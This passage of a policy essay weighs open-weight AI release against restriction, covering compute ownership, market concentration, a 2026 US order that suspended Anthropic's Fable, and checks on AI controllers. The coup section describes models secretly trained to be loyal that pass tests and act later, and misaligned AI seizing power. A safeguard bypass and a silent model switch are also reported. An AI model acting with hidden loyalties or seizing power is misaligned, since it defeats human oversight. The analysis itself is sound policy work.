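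Several of these would take years, so early forecasts are especially valuable in biology. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known threats. Governments that acted on that statement would have gained far more time than the lag between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent provides. Nobody has measured that lag as carefully for dangerous biology as for hacking, so assuming that four to seven months applies to both would be unsafe.

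The buffer can also end suddenly. Toner warns that a new technique could make models already downloaded much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is close to an example, since Z.ai more than doubled an existing open-weight model's score on ExploitBench through further training alone. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced very fast and several new threats arrived within a few years. She also does not offer it as an answer to loss of control.

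She also does not apply her argument to the frontier. Chip controls cannot stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement, but she thinks they are a much more realistic way to limit who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Restrictions may therefore last longest against companies and states that want to build the most powerful models, and fail soonest against a small group that wants one dangerous ability. This is a problem for the case for restriction, which relies heavily on the danger from such groups. It also supports a fear behind the case for wide access, because the restrictions most likely to last are the ones that let only a few companies or states build the most powerful models.

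## Whether releasing model weights spreads power

Even if only a few companies can build the most powerful models, they could share them by publishing the weights. Supporters of wide access propose this remedy for concentrated power more often than any other. How well it works depends on how much of a company's power comes from its weights and how much comes from its data centres, customers and money, which publishing the weights doesn't share.

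### Power that follows the chips

In his August reply to Baker, Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules are, mainly because of "the extreme implications of the scaling laws". If more compute reliably produces a better model, the company that can afford the most compute will usually have the best one. He thinks open weights help a little but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because they move power towards whoever has the most chips, meaning roughly the frontier developers and perhaps hardware suppliers. According to Fortune, he said this was very different from predicting that only one or a few companies would exist.

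Suppose a developer publishes a model, and each running copy needs eight chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. A university with 80 such chips can run 10 copies. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so it could run more than 200,000 copies with the same weights. Ten copies are plenty for a historian translating an archive, but not for someone trying to search all the world's software for flaws in a week.

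Critics of the large technology companies made a similar argument three years before Amodei. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued that even the most open AI systems do not guarantee democratic access. A course page from Aalborg University summarises their three reasons: a few companies have most of the compute, preparing good training data is expensive, and companies use the word "open" for their own purposes. Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, is a prominent critic of Big Tech, while Amodei's company sells closed models, so a shared commercial interest cannot explain why they agree.

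Open release can even make it harder for a model's developer to gather data. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that when thousands of organisations run their own copies of a model, people's questions and feedback stay scattered among them. The company behind a closed model collects all of this in one place. But the scattering benefits users like Gladstein's dissident, who wants her questions to stay on her own computer.

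*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise warns that openness alone does not distribute power, because some users of open models have far more compute, data and expertise than others. Scott adds that the public gets access to a company's product but no share of its ownership and no say in how the company runs it.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data does not cover every chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

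If everyone could copy the best models, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose much of what they sell, while the cloud companies could still rent out chips. Power would move from one small group to another, partly overlapping one, since Google and Meta both own chips and build models. Four of the five largest chip owners backed the July letter on open weights. This fits the compute-owner argument, but many start-ups that own hardly any chips also signed the letter, so the chip owners' support is only weak evidence of their motives.

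The frontier developers may also come to use most of the world's compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20% of the total, and their compute grows a third faster than the world's. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023.

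People who use open models compete with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI for the same chips. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thinks demand from those two companies is the most likely cause. An organisation that has free weights but no hardware of its own has to pay the higher price.

### The right to leave

Supporters of open weights reply that an open model can protect people who never use it. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), by Hrant Kostanyan, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. A supplier who knows that customers can switch to a downloadable model has to offer them better terms.

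The highest price that a supplier can charge such a customer is roughly

cost of running the open model + value of the closed model's extra quality + cost of switching

*全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American companies paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. Suppose a company can run an open model for $0.13, values the closed model's better answers at another $0.50, and would spend $0.10 on switching, all per million tokens. It will switch to the open model if the closed model's supplier charges more than $0.73. If the work is worth $3 to the company and there is no alternative, the supplier can charge up to $3. Having the open model available can therefore save the company up to $2.27 per million tokens, even if it never switches.

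A few cents per million tokens can matter a great deal to a small company. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* explains that a start-up with an 80% margin has 80 cents of each dollar of revenue left for engineering and sales. The cost of running AI has pushed many start-ups' margins down to 45%. Foundation Capital invests in such companies, so it gains when models get cheaper, but its arithmetic is right. It expects the frontier developers to remain powerful, but to earn their higher prices by offering better products rather than by being the only source.

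The right to leave also limits what suppliers can demand besides money, such as permission to keep a customer's data. That right may matter even more to governments. Interconnects AI's *Dean Ball on open models and government control* asks why anyone would let a single American company, or the American government, control their relationship to such a powerful technology. When the June order led Anthropic to disable Fable and Mythos, a foreign ministry that depended on them had no say. It could have kept working if it had been running a downloaded model.

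Anthropic accepts that open weights give customers more control, but says only that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

Customers do seem to switch between open and closed models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models rose and fell with their relative prices and abilities. It is harder to tell whether open models have pushed down the price of closed ones. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) observes that frontier models are getting cheaper at any given level of performance, and concludes that open models threaten them less than it appears. But a supplier worried about losing customers would also cut its prices, so price figures alone are not enough to separate the effects of competition from those of technical progress.

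The right to leave is of little use unless somebody keeps publishing good new models, and at present it is mostly Chinese companies that do. According to 岳, 89% of American companies' spending on open models goes to Chinese models, and 61% goes to Moonshot's Kimi alone.

### Market shares

Kostanyan's main evidence for concentration is that three providers account for 88% of American companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. He works for Reflection, which makes open models, but the figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and it is out of date. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts the three providers' combined share of spending in this market at 95%, with Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. A year earlier their shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American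 business decision-makers. But if open weights were making the market less concentrated, one would expect the combined share to fall, and it rose by seven points in a year.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. This gives at least 2,770 for 2025 and 4,067 for 2026. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The same sum for spending on open models, using the five largest shares, is 4,125.

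By this measure the market for open-weight models is as concentrated as the whole market, but its leader, Moonshot, has less power over customers because it cannot withdraw a version of Kimi that it has published, and other companies can sell access to that version. OpenRouter is a platform that offers models from dozens of developers through one interface. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the number of companies running models for its customers grew from 78 to 131 in a year. Several of these companies often compete to serve the same model.

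Open models look much more important when measured in tokens rather than dollars. In Menlo's data, their share of use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. On OpenRouter, they handled 78% of tokens in the last full week of November, up from 31% a year before, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open models handled 56% of tokens in August on a similar platform run by the software company Vercel. Developers who want to switch between models are more likely to use such platforms, so Menlo's 19% is probably closer to the figure for ordinary companies.

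Open models' low prices explain why their share of spending is so much smaller than their share of use. If open models handle 19% of tokens at $0.13 per million and closed models handle 81% at $0.70, open models earn about 4% of the money, which matches Menlo's finding. Open models can therefore be widely used even with a 4% share of spending. But spending shows who can pay for the next training run, and most of it still goes to three companies.

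Those companies are also selling more of the finished products. According to Menlo, annual spending on coding agents made by the AI laboratories grew in a year from $1 billion to $24 billion, out of a $34 billion market. A software firm that builds its own coding tool can replace the model inside it, but a customer who buys Anthropic's or OpenAI's agent gets the model, the tool and the billing from one company, and would have to change all three to leave.

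### Yesterday's ability and today's best

AI prices have fallen so fast that many more people can now afford abilities that were once expensive. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

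Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and finds that running the newest models has meanwhile become 3 to 18 times more expensive. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to the cost of real work, which includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking results. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall.

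Suppose that in year 0 a clinic pays $130,000 to use the best model for a year's work, and that the price of the same ability falls 13-fold a year. Suppose also that training the best model costs $2 billion in year 0 and that this cost triples every year, which is about how fast OpenAI's total spending on compute has been growing.

| Year | A year's use of an AI as good as the best one in year 0 | Training the best new model |
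|---|---|---|
| 0 | $130,000 | $2 billion |
| 1 | $10,000 | $6 billion |
| 2 | $769 | $18 billion |
| 3 | $59 | $54 billion |

From year 2, a clinic with $1,000 to spend can afford the old ability. A university consortium with $10 billion could have trained the best model in year 1 but not in year 2. Almost everyone now has access to the old ability, but fewer organisations than before can build the best model.

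How much power the clinic gains depends on how it uses the AI. A model that reads an X-ray correctly is just as useful to the clinic even if an insurance company has a better one. But if the clinic uses its $769 model to dispute a bill, and the insurer responds with the best model of year 2, the clinic may do no better than it did without AI. Having a better model than an opponent also matters in lawsuits, share trading, election campaigns and war, and falling prices do little to spread that advantage.

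A company can also make an old ability almost free without releasing a model's weights, though its customers then have to accept its terms. Both models in the science example, o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are closed models from OpenAI.

### Who would pay for the next model

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who now works for OpenAI, thinks open weights may spread power by weakening the companies that pay for progress. In a passage Willison quotes, he says laboratories have only a few months after releasing a model to make the money they need before competitors catch up and margins shrink.

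Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month, after running costs, until someone gives away an equivalent. The developer profits by $2 billion if that happens after seven months, but loses $1 billion if it happens after four, and investors may then refuse to pay for the next model. Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason, meaning that they slow AI down. He expects a world dominated by them to end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that both claims rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

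So far, investment has not suffered. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and Menlo estimates that companies and their customers spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that goes into developing models. But this does not refute Ball, because closed models still earn most of the money. A real test of his argument would come if open models earned half of it. People who signed *Pacing the Frontier* might welcome slower investment.

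Open developers could suffer too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi asks where the money for open models will come from, since training costs far more in hardware and energy than traditional open-source software did. If open developers rely on distillation, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", and would have less to copy if closed developers spent less. He thinks Chinese industrial policy probably pays for some open models, but warns that outsiders can only speculate about how much. If he is right, a state is already helping to provide AI, though for most users it is a foreign one.

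### Compute, competition and interoperability

Shared public compute addresses the shortage of computing power that remains when model weights are released. Konwinski wants his research commons to have frontier-scale compute, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that open source will not democratise AI without public institutions. But compute on that scale is expensive. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. A commons with $1 billion a year, about a fortieth of that, could run and study open models on a large scale but could not train a rival to the best closed one. Whoever allocated the computing time would also gain power over researchers.

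Competition law can stop companies from adding to their power by buying rivals or signing exclusive contracts. It could also require cloud companies to rent chips to everyone on equal terms, including their competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it. But American law does not generally punish a company for winning customers with a better product, and many of Anthropic's customers may have chosen it because its product was better. Breaking up a developer would leave each part with less money to train a model that cost as much as before.

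Interoperability means customers can move from one supplier to another without rebuilding their systems. OpenRouter offers a simple version of this, since a developer can change models without writing a new connection for each company. In the earlier example, if a common interface cut the cost of switching from $0.10 to $0.02, the highest price the supplier could charge would fall from $0.73 to $0.65. Interoperability works between closed models too, so it can increase competition without giving anyone weights that they could misuse. But two models may respond differently to the same instructions, and a company whose agents have spent a year learning its procedures might still find it hard to move. A common interface is also of little use without good alternatives, so it works best alongside several strong competitors or a good open model.

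### Customers and citizens

Releasing a model's weights gives more people the power to use it privately, change it, study it and keep it even if a supplier or government wants to withdraw it. It also gives some bargaining power to people who stay with a closed model. It does much less to spread the power to run millions of copies, build the next model or decide whether the public gets access to it.

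The case for wide access relies on many holders of AI being able to check a powerful few, not just on better deals for customers. Some checks need only a good enough model. A journalist with an open model can search a million leaked documents for evidence of corruption, even if the government has a thousand times as many chips. Other checks depend on how much computing power each side has. A small opposition party could not match a government that ran 100,000 copies of the same model to write propaganda and argue with voters. And while a company unhappy with its AI supplier can switch to another, access to a model does not let citizens replace a police force that watches them.

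## Whether those who control restricted AI can be kept in check

The case for restricting powerful AI depends on having some way to restrain the people who control it, because its third premise is that a few supervised holders are less dangerous than many. Citizens who cannot replace their police likewise need some other way to restrain the people in charge of the police. Accepting the premise means trusting the companies that keep the strongest models, the officials who supervise those companies, and the individual employees who can alter a model or use it before anyone else.

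### Seizing power with few helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how one person or a small group might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They mean AI that is more capable than people at most kinds of work.

A coup normally needs the help of many officers and soldiers, any of whom may refuse or raise the alarm. AI systems loyal only to the plotters would remove this protection. Suppose that a coup needs 50 people and that each has an independent 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is then about 8%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the plotters need only five people, and the chance rises to about 77%.

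Real soldiers watch one another, so a refusal may spread through a whole army or never happen at all. The figures therefore show only the direction of the effect, which is the reverse of that in the earlier calculation about many holders. In that calculation, a larger group was more dangerous because any member could cause a catastrophe alone, whereas a coup is harder when more people have to go along with it. Restricting AI reduces the number of people who could start a pandemic, but if AI replaces officials and soldiers, fewer people could stop a coup. Unlike gradual disempowerment, such a coup could happen quickly, and it would require somebody to plan it.

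The leader of an AI project could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. It would behave normally in every test and act on its loyalty only later, for example after the army had installed it in autonomous weapons. If the developer used that model to help build the next one, the model might pass on its loyalty.

A developer can already make a public model treat some users differently without telling them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), users were notified of the switch in every case except distillation. This was the policy Konwinski criticised. Researchers accused Anthropic of misleading its users and hampering open-source research, and on 11 June, two days after the release,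 the company apologised and made the switches visible. Anthropic was protecting a product from copying, not plotting against anyone, but a researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model was weak or its developer had intervened.

Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access. If only a few executives or officials could use an AI with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, they could build up power until nobody could stop them. Every restricted release creates some exclusive access, though usually for a short time and to fewer abilities than these.

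Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and oversee the leading projects more closely. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that someone who planted a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI could not control an entire army.

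These measures have weaknesses. A leader who controls a model's training can remove its tendency to refuse illegal orders, so the rules work only if other people have the power to stop that leader. A model that did refuse would sometimes have to judge who was in charge, for instance after a disputed election, and a wrong judgement could help the usurper. A secret loyalty is difficult to test for if the model reveals it only in a situation that no tester thinks of. Sharing the strongest systems gives thieves more places to steal them from and increases the number of people who might misuse them.

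Plotters would also risk losing control of the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use people to control it. If so, giving a few people exclusive control of AI makes loss of control more likely, which weakens the argument that limiting AI to a few holders keeps it safe.

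### A ruler with no rivals

Some defenders of concentrated control think that one person or a small group commanding an obedient superintelligence might rule well. Past rulers had to fight off rivals, reward allies and fear what would happen to them if they fell, which made many of them worse. A ruler whose AI made them completely secure would have much less reason to be cruel, and could make everyone comfortable while giving up almost nothing. Most people wish others more good than harm, so an average person in that position might even improve with time. These defenders think giving everybody an AI that can invent new weapons would be riskier, because somebody would use it for that, and preventing this would take surveillance so thorough that it would concentrate power anyway.

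History gives reasons to doubt that those who control restricted AI can be kept in check. King Leopold II treated his subjects far better in Belgium, where he was a constitutional monarch, than in the Congo, which he ruled as his personal possession and where people had no power to resist him. His regime's brutality there killed enormous numbers of people. A defender of concentrated control can answer that Leopold needed forced labour to get the Congo's rubber, whereas a ruler with superintelligent AI would need nothing from anybody. But such a ruler would also have no practical reason to listen to people or keep them alive. An AI trained to please could encourage the ruler's worst ideas, and even a well-meaning ruler could impose a religion or ideology on everyone. If several such rulers competed, the ones who spent least on their subjects might win.

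The hopeful argument also depends on the ruler being secure, but then nobody could remove a cruel ruler, even if nine out of ten possible rulers would be kind. A small group whose members all had to agree would be safer than one person, because a sadist could not act alone. People on opposite sides of this question tend to agree that it would be better not to build such an AI, or to build one that acts on good values instead of obeying whoever owns it.

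### One Western project or several

A government that wanted tight control could merge the leading AI companies into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with leaving several projects in place. The research organisation Forethought, which published it as well as *AI-Enabled Coups*, calls it a rough research note.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would end the race between them, so none would have to neglect safety to keep up. The gain might be modest, because teams inside one project can race too, and a government could regulate separate companies instead. Competition also has some benefits, since companies look for faults in their rivals' systems and some publish safety research to appear more responsible.

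The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause once AI became dangerous. If the United States is 9 months ahead and a merger gains it 6 more, its lead grows to 15 months if China does nothing. But if China merges its own projects and gains 8 months, the lead shrinks to 7. A merged project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. Politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause, however long the lead. China might also try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

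Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, though it cannot say by how much. No other Western developer would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose the merged project's misconduct. The project would not have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would probably get less capable AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

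Careful design could reduce these dangers. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could ban it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a government can reverse such policies, whereas companies in a competitive market have to offer good products to survive. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it became very powerful.

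Merging AI companies into a single project could make their model weights more or less secure against theft. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but foreign spies would try harder to get into it. It might also have so many employees and buildings that it would be easier to infiltrate than the separate companies were. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen, so the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A merged project would be safer if its risk were also 10%, but less safe if more determined attacks raised its risk above 27%. Forethought thinks a merger would be more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try.

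The paper concludes that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, because the extra concentration of power would be extreme and the benefits doubtful. It leaves open how concentrated power would become with several projects, and how well regulation could slow a race between them. It also finds no clear way to weigh a better chance of beating China against a greater risk of dictatorship at home.

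The comparison assumes that separate companies are at least partly independent of the government. Eighteen months later, the US government took control of who could use one company's best models, without merging any companies.

### The order of June 2026

An executive order that the White House published on 2 June 2026 provides for the government to preview the most capable AI models before anyone else outside the company that developed them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the preview is officially voluntary and that a classified threshold determines which models it covers. Federal screening can take up to 30 days, according to the Stimson Center.

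Anthropic released Fable a week later. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The table combines that account with Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

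| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners |
| 11 June | Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got round Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The government barred all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again |
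| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |

On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, they then called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the danger. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out, and customers had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

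The government's stated reason was national security. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards, and Amazon and at least five other companies had called to warn them. A senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by its response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

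Amazon's researchers had persuaded Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She thought the government's response was disproportionate and said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

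Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with Amazon's report could test its claim by putting the same requests to the other models. The order included no evidence that an outsider could test. Even so, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests about ordinary programming more often than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

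Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Stimson Center warns that officials can use export controls to punish companies that displease them as well as to protect the public. But the government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for twelve days before clearing it on 9 July, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). So the quarrel with Anthropic cannot explain the whole policy, though it may have affected how officials treated the company.

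### Countries that depend on American models

The order cut off America's allies along with its adversaries. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Restrictions on Mythos also left many major British banks without the model, according to a Reuters report that the law firm CMS cites.

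In July the House of Commons science committee warned that other countries could cut Britain off from AI "at the whim of its partners". According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, the committee mentioned the limits on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It said the government had "no coherent strategic framework" for using science and technology partnerships to support its diplomacy.

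By August Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and its first dedicated minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, according to the law firm TLT (2026). That month the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent review of how losing access to frontier models would affect the country's economy and security. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), which describes the report, says the June order prompted the review and that officials expected to finish it within weeks.

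Data centres on British soil may not help much. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing power but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign companies own or control much of the rest. Even if Britain downloaded an open-weight model, which no American official could withdraw, it might still have to run the model on computers that an American company could switch off.

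Before the order, Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted that access to frontier AI would become scarce. He expected governments to restrict access for security reasons at first, and then to use it as leverage in other disputes, such as trade negotiations. He also pointed out that foreign customers have less bargaining power with AI companies than they had with software companies. Microsoft could sell one more copy of a program at almost no cost, whereas an AI company needs scarce chips to serve each additional customer.

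Leicht suggests that allies offer cheap electricity to American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models. If a company broke the agreement, its data centre would lose its power supply. If the US government forced the company to break it, the companies with money at stake would lobby against the decision. Lobbying might shorten a ban, but Fable disappeared within hours, before lobbying could have helped. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend agreements between governments instead of commercial contracts. A president could break such an agreement too, but doing so would cause more diplomatic damage.

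Some countries may turn to Chinese AI, as the Stimson Center expects, but they would then depend on Beijing instead of Washington, at least for new models.

### Whether rivals can restrain one another

Competition between developers is the check people have tried most. In June it gave Anthropic's customers other models to use and gave outsiders something to compare Fable with. This made it possible to show that other companies' models could find the same flaws. Amazon also looked for weaknesses in a product it did not make. Its motives are unclear, since it is a major investor in Anthropic, and companies that do compete have a reason to exaggerate each other's faults.

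Competition did much less to restrain the American government. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* reports that OpenAI also released its newest models through American vetting, one customer at a time. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". A British company with two American suppliers had little protection against an American official who could delay both. Forethought expected several projects to create more independent centres of power, but these two developers were not independent of Washington in releasing their best models. A developer outside American control is a stronger check on Washington, provided its own government does not interfere with it.

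### What outside evaluators can see

Before its release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic spend thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a technique that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic says that US government testers at CAISI later examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The tests did not prevent the order. The administration acted on a report from Amazon within a day, and no rule required officials to ask the evaluators first.

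The evaluators were also looking for misuse by Anthropic's customers. To restrain Anthropic itself, they would need to examine how the company trained a model, who could change the model, and what staff did with it before release. They would also need to be able to publish a warning without the company's permission.

Britain has not given its evaluators these powers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists several gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. It also lists gaps in independent verification of companies' safety claims, controls on companies' internal use of models, the power to stop a dangerous system, and whistleblower protection. Whistleblowers are especially important for detecting secret loyalties, because an employee who helped train a model may know things that no test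 would reveal.

Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they would see much more of what the companies do. But if the evaluators worked for the government, they would be poorly placed to expose an official who was planning to misuse the company's models. An evaluator who answered to the legislature or a court would be more useful for that.

### Published rules

The threshold in the June executive order is classified. Companies that don't know it cannot follow it in advance, and journalists and most judges cannot check whether officials apply it evenly. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House, which would make the nominally voluntary preview mandatory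 in practice.

The government has a reason for some secrecy, because attackers could learn from a detailed threshold which abilities worry it most or what its own hackers can do. But it could keep the technical tests secret and still publish who makes the decision, what evidence they need, how long they may take and where a company can appeal. Had it done so, the officials who acted in June would have had to follow a known procedure, even if the public never saw the test results.

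Anthropic has proposed a partial alternative. After the order, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

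Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same things. A shared scale could make it harder for officials to treat a minor flaw as an emergency and for companies to dismiss a serious one. But the government would not be bound by it, and companies that write their own scale may make it too lenient, a familiar form of regulatory capture. The scale also covers only what customers do, so it would not help against a developer that misused its own model.

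After the silent switches in Fable, a simpler rule would be to require developers to tell users whenever they are given a weaker model. Anthropic now does this for requests about distillation, but only because researchers complained. Another company could switch models secretly unless a law forbade it and someone had the right to check.

### Divided authority

A plot to misuse restricted AI would be harder to carry out if it needed the consent of a company, a government department and a court. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department tested this idea. Anthropic, a private company, refused to let the state use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a government laboratory might have found it much harder to refuse. The department then labelled Anthropic a security risk.

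Anthropic also refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily in June, but it obeyed the government's order and settled the matter through negotiation. Bove points out that the company relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reasons to reach an agreement. A company that needs the government's money and approval can resist it for a while, but is a weaker check on its power than an independent court.

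Anthropic has also divided authority within the company. Its October filing to go public set out a structure that gives ordinary shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The company went public on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's shares, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their shares, which they can do without losing control. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

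This structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to spend less on safety. It also means the public can buy most of the company without being able to overrule its founders. The trustees are the main internal check, since they can choose a board that disagrees with the founders. The trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow that power to be changed. How strong it is will become clear only if the trustees oppose the founders over something that matters, such as whether to release a profitable model.

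### The same models for courts and opponents

Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the strongest systems, which could include giving courts, legislators, opposition parties and journalists the same models as the people they are supposed to watch. No government appears to have tried this on a meaningful scale. Such access might have let a judge's technical advisers run Amazon's requests on Fable and other models in June and decide for themselves whether Fable was unusually dangerous. Legislators could use a strong model to search a department's records or to test a system that the army wanted to buy.

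The proposal gives more people access without publishing any weights. As a hypothetical example, suppose 300 vetted users each had an independent 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe with the model. The total risk would be about 0.3%. If a million people had the same unrestricted model and each posed the same risk, a catastrophe would be almost certain. A country can greatly increase the number of institutions able to check its leaders while adding far fewer users than a public release would.

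However, a court that used the model through the developer's own service would have to trust that developer not to read its questions, weaken the answers or withdraw access during a dispute. Running a secure copy on the court's own computers would avoid this, but the court would need the hardware and staff to run it, and thieves would have another place to steal the model from. If the model had a secret loyalty, every institution using it would be affected, so the courts would be safer with a second model from an independent developer.

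Somebody would also have to choose the recipients. On 26 June, the US government restored access to Mythos for a group of American companies and federal agencies. Many of them could use it to repair software, but few have the job of opposing the government.

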